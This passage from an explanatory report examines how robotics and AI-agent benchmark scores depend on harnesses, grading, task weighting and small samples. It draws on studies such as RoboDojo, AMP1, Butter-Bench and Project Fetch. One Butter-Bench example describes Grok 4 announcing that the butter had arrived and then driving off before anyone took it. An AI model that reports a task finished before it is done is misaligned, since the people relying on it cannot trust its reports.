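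Testing older models in the newer harness would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its memory. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% on the 55 secret games with the Provider Adapter, most of the apparent improvement from it to Astra would be due to software that stopped discarding the model's reasoning. OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games suggests that it wouldn't reach 80%, in which case most of the improvement would be due to the model.

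Only developers can run the most informative experiment. They would train two copies of a model, identical except that one never practised on grid puzzles or grid games, and test both on ARC-AGI-3. If the copy without practice did nearly as well, that would strongly support Chollet's view that the capability advanced. If it scored only a few per cent, the format explanation would be right, at least for that model. Short of this, a developer could disclose whether its training included such games and roughly how many.

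Testing the complaint about the moving target would require someone to write down rules for generating new problems that people can solve without training, then produce a few hundred and keep them all, including those that current models find easy. If the best models did well on these from the first day, the earlier rises probably reflected something general. If they started near zero again, although no one had picked the problems to defeat them, the earlier versions had measured something narrower than the ability to learn what a person can learn. OpenAI reports some evidence for the first possibility. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the end of its training data. But this is one success, in a sequel to a well-known game, and OpenAI chose to report it. The same model was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, so at least one of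 the two results was a poor guide to how well it learns new games.

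## How is a robot's competence tested, and how much do scores depend on the test?

Tests of physical robots are harder to repeat and score than the games in ARC-AGI-3, which always start in the same state and which a program scores. A robot never gets exactly the same start twice, and a person has to put the cup back, decide whether a cup lying on its side counts as "on the plate", and wait for an overheated arm to cool. Researchers deal with this by simulating the robot, repeating a fixed set of tasks on real hardware, or having people at many sites compare two systems without knowing which is which.

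### Simulated robots

RoboDojo, a benchmark that a group of universities released in July 2026, includes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model under test receives simulated camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. The simulator calculates how those movements affect the objects, and a program checks whether the final state meets the conditions for success. A random seed determines the objects, positions and lighting for each attempt, so the simulator can recreate the same scene exactly for the next model. Each model makes 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in all (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboDojo*). It gets a success rate, which counts only finished tasks, and a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress.

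Many of the 30 models tested were vision-language-action models, which are trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. On 3 July 2026 the best model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an average success rate of 8.8%. Three human experts who operated the simulated arms through virtual-reality controls reached 76.0%.

In simulation, nobody has to reset the table between attempts, so an extra attempt takes only computing time. Most of the effort goes into building the simulator. Chris Paxton, a roboticist quoted in the newsletter Understanding Robots, points out that someone has to get the friction, the masses and the contact between objects right, and that this gets harder as the simulation grows.

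The program that grades the attempts can also be wrong. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, November 2026) describes AMP1, a harness built by a team at Apple that lets a general AI model command a robot directly. The team tested it on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks from the chipmaker Nvidia. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the model, AMP1 failed 173 of 1,200 attempts, and the team blamed the benchmark for 121 of those failures. In 77, an ordinary gripper couldn't handle the object's shape or weight, and in 44 the grading program rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. The success rate was 85.6% on all 120 tasks and 96.2% on the 95 without such problems. Some of this rise would happen with any system, because leaving out tasks that it often fails raises its average. The Apple team itself also decided which failures to blame on the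 benchmark. Still, when most of the remaining failures are disputed, the scores are weak evidence of which of two strong systems is better.

### Fixed tasks on real robots

RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on real hardware, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. The tasks include plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. Before each trial, a person moves the objects until they match a picture of the required arrangement overlaid on the live camera view. Each model gets 10 trials per task, or 180 in all. Three people independently score each trial without knowing which model they are watching, and the benchmark averages their scores. The organizers publish the videos and accept appeals.

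Only ten models had been tested this way by July 2026. The best, a 2025 model called π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, had a success rate of 12.8%. Human experts controlling the same arms succeeded every time.

RoboChallenge, another real-robot benchmark, keeps a fleet of robots that outside researchers can use over the internet. Its first set of tasks is called Table30. RoboDojo also offers remote testing. Laboratories can use either benchmark to test a model on a standard robot without buying one, and RoboDojo lets them do so without handing over a model that is still in development.

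Trials on real robots are slow. According to Understanding Robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. Hardware faults also affect the scores. Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on physical robots, ran 300 trials in September 2026 with arms that list at $2,999 each, and 25 of the trials ended because an arm overheated. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 61.9% of the tasks it attempted with those trials counted and 64.5% without them. A buyer who wants to know whether the job will get done should count an overheated arm as a failure, while a researcher comparing models might reasonably leave it out.

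### What twenty trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials has a success rate of 60%, but a robot with a somewhat different underlying rate could easily produce the same result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. More trials narrow it slowly:

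| Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

A model that fails all ten trials of a RoboDojo task could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. A tester needs about 350 trials per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time. Those 700 trials would take more than six days at Pantograph's pace.

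The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that future attempts will resemble them. It accounts for chance variation on the chosen tasks, but not for how the results would differ on other tasks. A thousand trials of stacking blocks give a precise estimate of how well a robot stacks blocks, but almost no information about whether it can fold a shirt.

### Blind comparisons at many sites

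In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at a network of laboratories choose their own scenes and instructions, such as putting the ketchup in the bowl, instead of using fixed tasks. They run one model, put the objects back, run another, and say which did better, without knowing which model is which. The scene only has to be the same for those two runs, so other sites don't need to reproduce it. Each laboratory provides its own robot and staff time. *RoboArena* covers more than 600 such comparison episodes with seven models, and reports that this method ranked the models more accurately than conventional testing at a central site.

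To turn these preferences into a ranking, the organizers need a rating. NVIDIA describes RoboArena's ratings as Elo scores, after the system that chess players use. In the basic version of that system, a model with rating A beats a model with rating B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The organizers choose the ratings that best fit the available results, so a network of laboratories can rank models without testing every pair. In an invented example, model X beats model Y in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so X should be rated 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191 points above Y. If Y beats Z in 10 of 15, the odds are 2 to 1 and the gap is about 120 points. X is then 311 points above Z, which implies odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of beating Z, even though nobody has compared the two.

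The basic system gives each model a single number, so the prediction will be wrong if Z is good at whatever X is bad at. The ratings are also only relative. A model that drops the ketchup halfway to the bowl beats one that never picks it up, so the top-rated model could fail at most of what people ask it to do. A buyer would also need to see a success rate.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

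The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot system's performance in simulation and on real hardware. The gap matters less if simulation ranks models in the same order as tests on hardware do, because developers could then use cheap simulated tests to decide which model to improve.

NVIDIA says on RoboLab's leaderboard page that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's ratings. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, PolaRiS, another simulated test, also correlates well with real performance, although its creators don't keep the list of models up to date.

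RoboDojo's results are less reassuring about how well simulation predicts performance on real robots. It reports scores in both settings for ten models, and the rank correlation between them is 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and about 0 would mean no relationship. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. Most of the agreement comes from two models that scored almost nothing in either setting, and without them the correlation falls to 0.19. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on real robots.

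This comparison is an imperfect measure of the gap, because the real tasks are not copies of the simulated ones and the models learned from separate demonstrations for each. Chen and colleagues say they didn't design the real tasks to measure direct transfer. But using the simulated leaderboard to choose a robot model assumes that its ranking carries over to other tasks, and the ranking mostly didn't carry over for the eight models that showed some competence.

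Simulated tasks are not necessarily easier than real ones. π0.5 succeeded more often on RoboDojo's real tasks (12.8%) than on its simulated ones (6.9%), and so did the human experts. This may be because the tasks differed, and it may also be because it is hard to work through a headset without feeling what the gripper is touching.

The Apple team's real trials agree better with their simulated results. They tested three systems on 12 tasks with a single robot arm, and each system tried each task nine times. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts on RoboLab and 27.8% of the real trials. FLUX 3 Action, a newer robot model, got 42.9% and 45.4%. AMP1, with Claude Opus 5.5 as its model, got 82.8% and 96.3%. But three systems is a very small sample, and their scores differ so much that even a crude simulator would probably rank them correctly. Leaderboards are mostly meant to distinguish between similar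 models, which is harder.

### When the scene changes

By 2025, leading models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at LIBERO, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023. A variant called LIBERO-PRO moves the objects or changes the instructions, and there π0.5 succeeded in only 34.9% of the Apple team's attempts, even after training on LIBERO's demonstrations. A robot that has learned to reach for the spot where the bowl always stands can do very well on the original test but fail when the bowl is moved.

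NVIDIA complains that robot models are nearly always tested on scenes from the same visual source as their training scenes. Many language-model benchmarks have the same weakness.

RoboDojo allows a stricter comparison, because it tests the same models on the same 12 tasks in standard and altered scenes. The altered scenes have different backgrounds, lighting and objects, and as many as 25 added pieces of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22.0 out of 100 in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the altered ones. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with better spatial grounding, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. Every model lost at least 64% of its score, except one that had scored almost zero in the standard scenes. Human experts succeeded in 88% of attempts across both kinds of scene, so the altered scenes weren't impossible. However, RoboDojo makes all these changes at once, so its results don't show whether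 the lighting, the clutter or the new objects caused the drop.

Vague instructions also hurt the specialized robot models. On RoboLab, FLUX 3 Action's success rate fell from 42.9% to 28.4%, and π0.5's fell from 28.0% to 15.2%. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon hardly changed, going from 85.6% to 84.0%. It also succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO. A general AI model seems much better than the specialized ones at working out what the person wants when the scene or the wording is new.

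Even some of AMP1's failures on LIBERO-PRO depend on the grading. In nearly all of its failed attempts on one group of tasks, it stopped because it judged the task complete. The instructions don't specify which side of the stove is the front or how far a drawer has to open, but the grading program has an exact rule for both. A model trained on successful demonstrations can learn these unstated rules, which gives it an advantage unrelated to handling objects. The Apple team thinks a person would usually have accepted AMP1's interpretation. That is plausible, but a blind panel like RoboDojo's would be more convincing than the team's own review.

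### How GPT-6 Astra came to lead RoboDojo

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it outscored specialized robot models such as π0.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a separate robot model, but Astra could specify where the gripper should go. However, it paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most physical work.

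The newsletter later examined the results by type of task and found that Astra did extremely well on tasks that needed "book smarts" but only simple handling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements like putting tubes in a rack. The best specialized models were more precise but couldn't cope when the meaning of the instruction changed. Astra had the highest average because enough of the 42 tasks depended on knowledge.

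How RoboDojo calculates its average also matters. The 42 tasks belong to five categories:

- generalization to new scenes (12 tasks)
- precision (8)
- long sequences of steps (8)
- memory (6)
- open instructions that aren't in the training data (8)

RoboDojo averages the tasks in each category and then averages the five category averages. A memory task therefore counts for 1/30 of the total (1/5 × 1/6), and a generalization task for 1/60.

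The top two models in July 2026 show how much this can decide. These are their success rates:

| | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Spatial Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Precision | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Long sequences | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Open instructions | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| **Average** | **8.8%** | **8.0%** |
| Average without memory | 8.0% | 9.0% |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first because the test included six memory tasks. Without those tasks, Spatial Forcing would have come first, with no change to either model.

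Understanding Robots suggests that adding a couple of tasks of the kind Astra is weak at might have put another model first. Under RoboDojo's rule, adding precision tasks wouldn't give precision more weight, because the category would still count for a fifth of the score, but splitting it into two categories would. Either way, the ranking depends on how much the designers think tube insertion matters compared with arranging numbers, and no experiment can determine that. Someone who runs a medical laboratory should look at the precision score rather than the average.

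RoboDojo has since separated specialized robot models from systems like Astra on its simulated leaderboard. This makes each list easier to interpret but does not change the weights.

By November the best reported result was far higher. AMP1 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts on the 42 tasks without practice. After practising each task and saving notes on what had worked, it succeeded in 84.1% of attempts on layouts it hadn't seen. When it went through all the tasks just once, in sequence, and kept its notes, it reached 57.6%. The model was the same in all three cases. Many employers would care more about how well it does a rehearsed task (84.1%), since most robots do the same job every day, but how well it handles an unfamiliar one (26.4%) is closer to what people mean by general competence.

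### The same model with different controls

A language model controls a robot arm through a harness, which determines what the model sees, which commands it can give, and how long it must wait between them. The Apple team's results show how much scores can depend on both the model and the harness. With the same harness, AMP1, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts on RoboLab, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 51.6%, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.2%. But when the team replaced the camera images with written descriptions, Opus 5.5's success rate fell to 36.8%, about the same as the older model's. Another group had reported 25.3% for Opus 5.5 on 30 of the RoboLab tasks, using a harness called Astranomy.

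The robot's body is another variable. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested several language models on bodies including a robot arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

Harnesses can also differ in less obvious ways. In the Apple team's real trials, AMP1 could command the arm to recover after a collision triggered its safety stop, whereas the same kind of error ended the trial for π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. This advantage came from the harness rather than from skill at handling objects, but it probably explains only a little of AMP1's lead, since the other two models often picked up the wrong object.

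In Robocurve's tests in November 2026, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 66% of 120 real trials with one harness and in 97% of 120 with another. The 95% intervals are about 57% to 74% and 92% to 99%, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

With the original controls, the robot kept stopping to wait for the model's next response. Robocurve then added tools, built with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a smaller comparison in which robot arms had to stand three bottles upright and both versions could call the model equally often:

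| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the controls made no difference, all five failures would occur with the original controls only about 1.6% of the time, so this result is fairly strong despite the small numbers. The reason for the failures is less clear. A model that gets one movement out of each call may run out of calls before the third bottle is up, in which case the failures would reflect the limit on calls rather than the model's skill. Counting the failed attempts, each success cost about $329 with the original controls, 26 times as much as with the modified ones.

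Astra scores 66% when it has to stop and think between commands, and 97% with software that lets it plan a stretch of movement and carry it out. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows what the model can do with good tools.

Neither number measures how often Astra would succeed at physical tasks in general, because Robocurve picked the six tasks that Astra's earlier results suggested were its easiest. New trials give a fair estimate for those tasks, but a model's success rate on its six best tasks will nearly always be higher than on a random six. The choice would also bias any comparison with other models, whose easiest tasks may be different. And at 97%, the test is close to saturation. To find out whether the new tools help in general, a tester would run both harnesses on tasks that nobody had used to choose or adjust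 either harness.

### The models nobody outside has tested

Understanding Robots found almost no independent tests of the top American robot models. Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2, Skild's S1 and the robots from Figure and 1X look impressive in the companies' videos and blog posts, but the companies choose which attempts to show. The American models on leaderboards like RoboDojo come mostly from organizations with reasons to release their models openly, such as Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. The main exception is π0.5.

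Developers must publish their trained model and code to earn a verified place on the RoboDojo leaderboard. This makes results reproducible but excludes companies that treat their models as trade secrets. Those companies can test privately and report their results, which RoboDojo lists separately as unverified.

Chinese companies take part in robotics benchmarks more often than American ones. *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company's Spirit v1.6 took first place on RoboArena from an Nvidia model in June 2026. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* adds that Chinese firms lead in nearly every category of such benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the Chinese models are strong, but they can't show that those models are ahead of American ones that never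 entered.

Robocurve was founded to fill part of this gap. It says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that laboratories test their models in-house and that no independent group tests them continuously. Robocurve has a commercial interest in saying so, but Understanding Robots comes to much the same conclusion. So far Robocurve's published comparisons have mainly involved language models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the openly available MolmoAct2. On 25 November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a simulated humanoid test that covers nine models, all general ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

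This weakens the recent claims that general AI models now control robots better than specialized ones. Apart from FLUX 3 Action, the main specialized model the Apple team compared with AMP1 on real hardware was π0.5, a model from 2025, because that is the one outsiders can download. AMP1 beat π0.5 by a wide margin, but nobody outside the companies knows how AMP1 would compare with GEN-1.5 or S1.

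## Does skill at reasoning or at single movements carry over to whole physical jobs?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". If this claim, the original form of Moravec's paradox, still holds, a model's mathematics score is a poor guide to whether it can clear a table. Skill at single movements may also be a poor guide to whole jobs, since a robot that can open a jar, lift a pan and crack an egg may still be unable to make breakfast.

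### Why would easy things be hard?

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining perception and movement for something like a billion years, so we do them well, mostly unconsciously, and they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In Moravec's view, it feels difficult because we are still bad at it, not because it is especially difficult in itself. Engineers should therefore expect older human skills to be harder to copy.

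A recent foot race doesn't fit Moravec's account very well, since the account implies that running, which animals did long before any of them had hands, should be harder to engineer than picking up a drink. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, about 0.7 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that robots can do acrobatics that very few people can manage, but that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for them.

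Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, has a simpler explanation for why dancing is easy for robots: "the floor doesn't do anything". A running track also stays still and feels much the same at every step. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all move or change shape when a robot picks them up, each in a different way. Most physical work involves objects like these, so the sprint record is good evidence that robots have better motors and balance, but very little evidence that they can do useful work. Evolution may still explain why people underestimate how hard it is to pick up a can.

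The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which ones will be hard for machines. Few researchers work on problems that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, or on problems that seem hopeless for both, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. The remaining problems are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine difficulty will look like opposites even if they are unrelated. Face recognition is also a counterexample to the paradox, because it is an ancient human skill that machines have been good at for years.

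This is a strong objection to treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't show that reasoning ability carries over to physical work. The only way to find out is to test the same models on physical tasks.

### Language models at the controls

Many robots divide the work between a language model, the orchestrator, which decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model, which carries it out. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested the orchestrator alone by giving it a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map, send the robot to a point on it, and exchange messages with people. The job was to bring somebody butter. Six models each made five attempts at the whole job and at each of five parts of it.

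| Task | Best result by any model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 100% |

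The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the humans averaged 95%. Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, so its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 58%, far below the humans. The three human operators hadn't seen the tasks or the building beforehand, and they used the same tools as the models through a web page, so their advantage didn't come from having hands or better eyes.

Many of the failures had little to do with movement. Grok 4 drove back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as a likely match, turned for a better view, lost track of which way it was facing and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues concede that turning for a better view was sensible, although the scoring rule counts the attempt as a failure. They also attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to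 luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot drifted around the corner by accident.

They also conclude that training a model for "embodied reasoning" doesn't help, because Google's specialized Gemini ER 1.5 averaged only 27%. But luck could easily explain the difference between its 8 successes and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12. Google hadn't disclosed whether it built the specialized model on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Flash. If it was Flash, the training might have helped a weaker model a good deal. All six models are now outdated, but their failures are still interesting because knowing where they were and what people expected of them seem to be tasks for the orchestrator more than the body.

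Programming a robot is closer to what language models are known to be good at. In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. It randomly split them into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. That team took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 on its own couldn't get past connecting to the robot.

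*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the experiment in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

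Opus 4.7 could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock the ball roughly towards the start, but it still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed at the same point. People using the manufacturer's controller could bring the ball back after some practice, because they watched where it went and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

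Opus 4.7 was no worse at fetching than the amateurs' programs, but being 19 times faster at the earlier tasks didn't help it with the last one. The earlier tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the camera or writing a ball detector. Ilie and colleagues say that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control. Their result is good evidence that programming skill carries over to a robot's software, but weak evidence about anything that depends on how a ball rolls.

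The models of November 2026 can do much more, at least in simulation. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a humanoid test that Artificial Analysis (2026) released that month, a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks and gets five practice runs at each beforehand. The model writes the code that directs the robot, and a separate controller keeps the robot from falling. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. The score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, and Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

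All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. Astra also got full marks on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

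The average of 71 combines perfect scores for walking with scores near zero for grasping. The low grasping scores may partly reflect the simulated three-fingered hand, which could be hard for anyone to use. Asking a few people to load the same washing machine with the same simulated hand would help show whether this is the case.

### Do better language models make better robot controllers?

The best argument for transfer is that newer language models keep scoring higher on the same physical tests. On AA-Robotics-Sim, scores rose from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra to 71.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 57.5 for Claude Fable 5.2. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues had found a similar rise over a longer period. On their scale, which combines results from several robot bodies, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389.

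Anthropic also claims that it didn't train for this. Ilie and colleagues attribute Opus 4.7's progress to general scaling and say there was no concerted effort to improve robotics. Anthropic says in its launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. If this is right, it is a clear case of transfer, because improving a model for other purposes also made it better at controlling robots. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing what was in the training data.

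According to Epoch AI, companies such as Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist, which develop specialized robot models, use very different data, from simulations to recordings of real robots. But they all expect that training a model broadly first will work better than training one from scratch for each task. This became true of language models in the last decade, and Epoch sees early signs that it is now becoming true of robots.

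It is less clear that reasoning carries over. Berman and colleagues tested this fairly directly by running the same models with different amounts of reasoning, which mostly made no difference to how well the models controlled robots. On eleven navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100, whether it had no reasoning, a fixed budget or the maximum. On simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, newer models did worse with more reasoning. Mythos Preview was the clearest exception, improving from 40.2 at a low reasoning setting to 54.1 at the maximum.

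The researchers credit other improvements, including better vision and a better grasp of three-dimensional space. One of their experiments, which replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene, supports this. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they can't have been getting much from the pictures. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests they were using details the descriptions left out.

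Small additions to what the model could see sometimes helped more than extra thinking. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a movable marker that identified the object it pointed at and showed how far away that object was. A compass helped every model with the robot dog. It seems the models could already plan the movements to some degree but lost track of where things were.

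Language models are also too slow to keep a legged robot upright by direct commands. This requires about 83 decisions a second, 200 to 400 times more than the 0.2 to 0.4 that models make without extended reasoning. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models worked, so their results for direct control are an upper limit on real-time performance. Even with the pauses, the best model completed only 5.5% of the tasks when it had to control the arm directly, and no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

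This is why the language model usually supervises a faster system. In another experiment, language models could accept, change or replace movements proposed by MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. On standard tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some weaker models because it overruled good proposals too often. The researchers then added three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of those.

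The results look a little like the psychologists' account of practised and unpractised tasks. People who consciously monitor their feet on the stairs are more likely to trip, but conscious attention helps on an unfamiliar path in the dark. A reasoning model probably adds most when the routine has failed, if it can detect the failure. The newer Claude models were better at detecting failures than the older ones, which followed MolmoAct about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

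Models similarly depend on support in programming tests. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which a supervising model combines several candidate programs into one. Using only low-level building blocks, the system matched or beat human-written robot code on four of seven tasks. The failure in the headline refers to models without such help.

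Models also had trouble planning routes. In one test, a model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement in advance. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice example. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs, so they had probably learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to turn a map into a route. When the researchers asked models to steer a real robot dog one lap around the office corridors, all of them failed, mostly because they missed a turn or acted as if they had already taken it.

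### From one pick to a day's work

A robot arm may be able to move an item from one box to another, but a warehouse would need it to do this thousands of times a day, and the usual test results don't show whether it can. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) criticizes robot developers for typically making no more than 25 attempts, counting the successes within a fixed time limit, and reporting no margin of error.

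His benchmark replaces the single success rate with a curve, F(t), the share of attempts that have succeeded by time t. *Introducing PhAIL*, from his employer, Positronic Robotics, describes hundreds of blind runs for each of four vision-language-action models, all with the same arm, gripper and objects. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the results also include items moved per hour and the average time between failures, two figures that factories already use for other machines.

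Speed and reliability can put two robots in opposite orders. **The figures in this table are invented.**

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks completed within 20 seconds | 80% | 30% |
| Picks completed within 60 seconds | 85% | 98% |
| Items moved per hour | 150 | 90 |
| Average time between failures | about 2 minutes | about 33 minutes |

Robot A would rank far ahead in a test with a 20-second limit, but Robot B would rank first if the limit were 60 seconds. Robot A also moves more items, but it needs someone standing next to it. In a warehouse with no staff at night, Robot A would stop within minutes, so Robot B would get more done by morning even though it is slower at nearly every pick.

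Robots already in use can also be slow. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf and put them in a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot also had to retrain the robot whenever the warehouse stocked a new product.

Household tasks show how much a list of completed skills can leave out. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he had thought home robots were 15 years away. Three and a half months after he posted the challenges, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done 10 of them.

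That was much faster than Holson expected, but the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on most of the tasks. The company had also trained the robots separately for each task. Training them to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. An eight-year-old who can do most of Holson's tasks can probably do many others that nobody has listed, but we can't assume this of a robot trained separately for each task.

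Holson posted harder tasks in January 2026, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. The two he called "long horizon", taking out the trash and frying an egg, take less than five minutes.

Theophile Gervet, president of Genesis AI, told the newsletter that robotics companies like his should build skills lasting five to ten minutes, and that he expects general AI companies to supply the long-term planning. The newsletter suggests that planning and skills probably don't separate so neatly, because people often change the plan in response to what they notice while doing the work. A cook who finds that the pan sticks will cook the eggs differently, but a planner that is told only that the pan is on the stove won't have the information to make that change. Combining a good planner with good skills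 might still work, but the combined system needs to be tested as a whole.

### Sixteen jobs and eighty tasks

Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test released on 28 November 2026, is an attempt at this. Its designers took jobs from the US government's classification of occupations and recreated 16 workflows in settings such as a café, a shop, a warehouse and a laboratory. In one kind of workflow, the robot has to prepare a drink, which means finding the right items, operating the equipment and finishing the product. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, nine AI models took the test in two modes. (RLE-Bench, despite the similar name, is a separate benchmark and tests robot engineering.)

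In one mode, the models controlled free-floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. In the other mode, the models controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with the usual limits on how its arms bend and reach, and none of the nine models completed any workflows.

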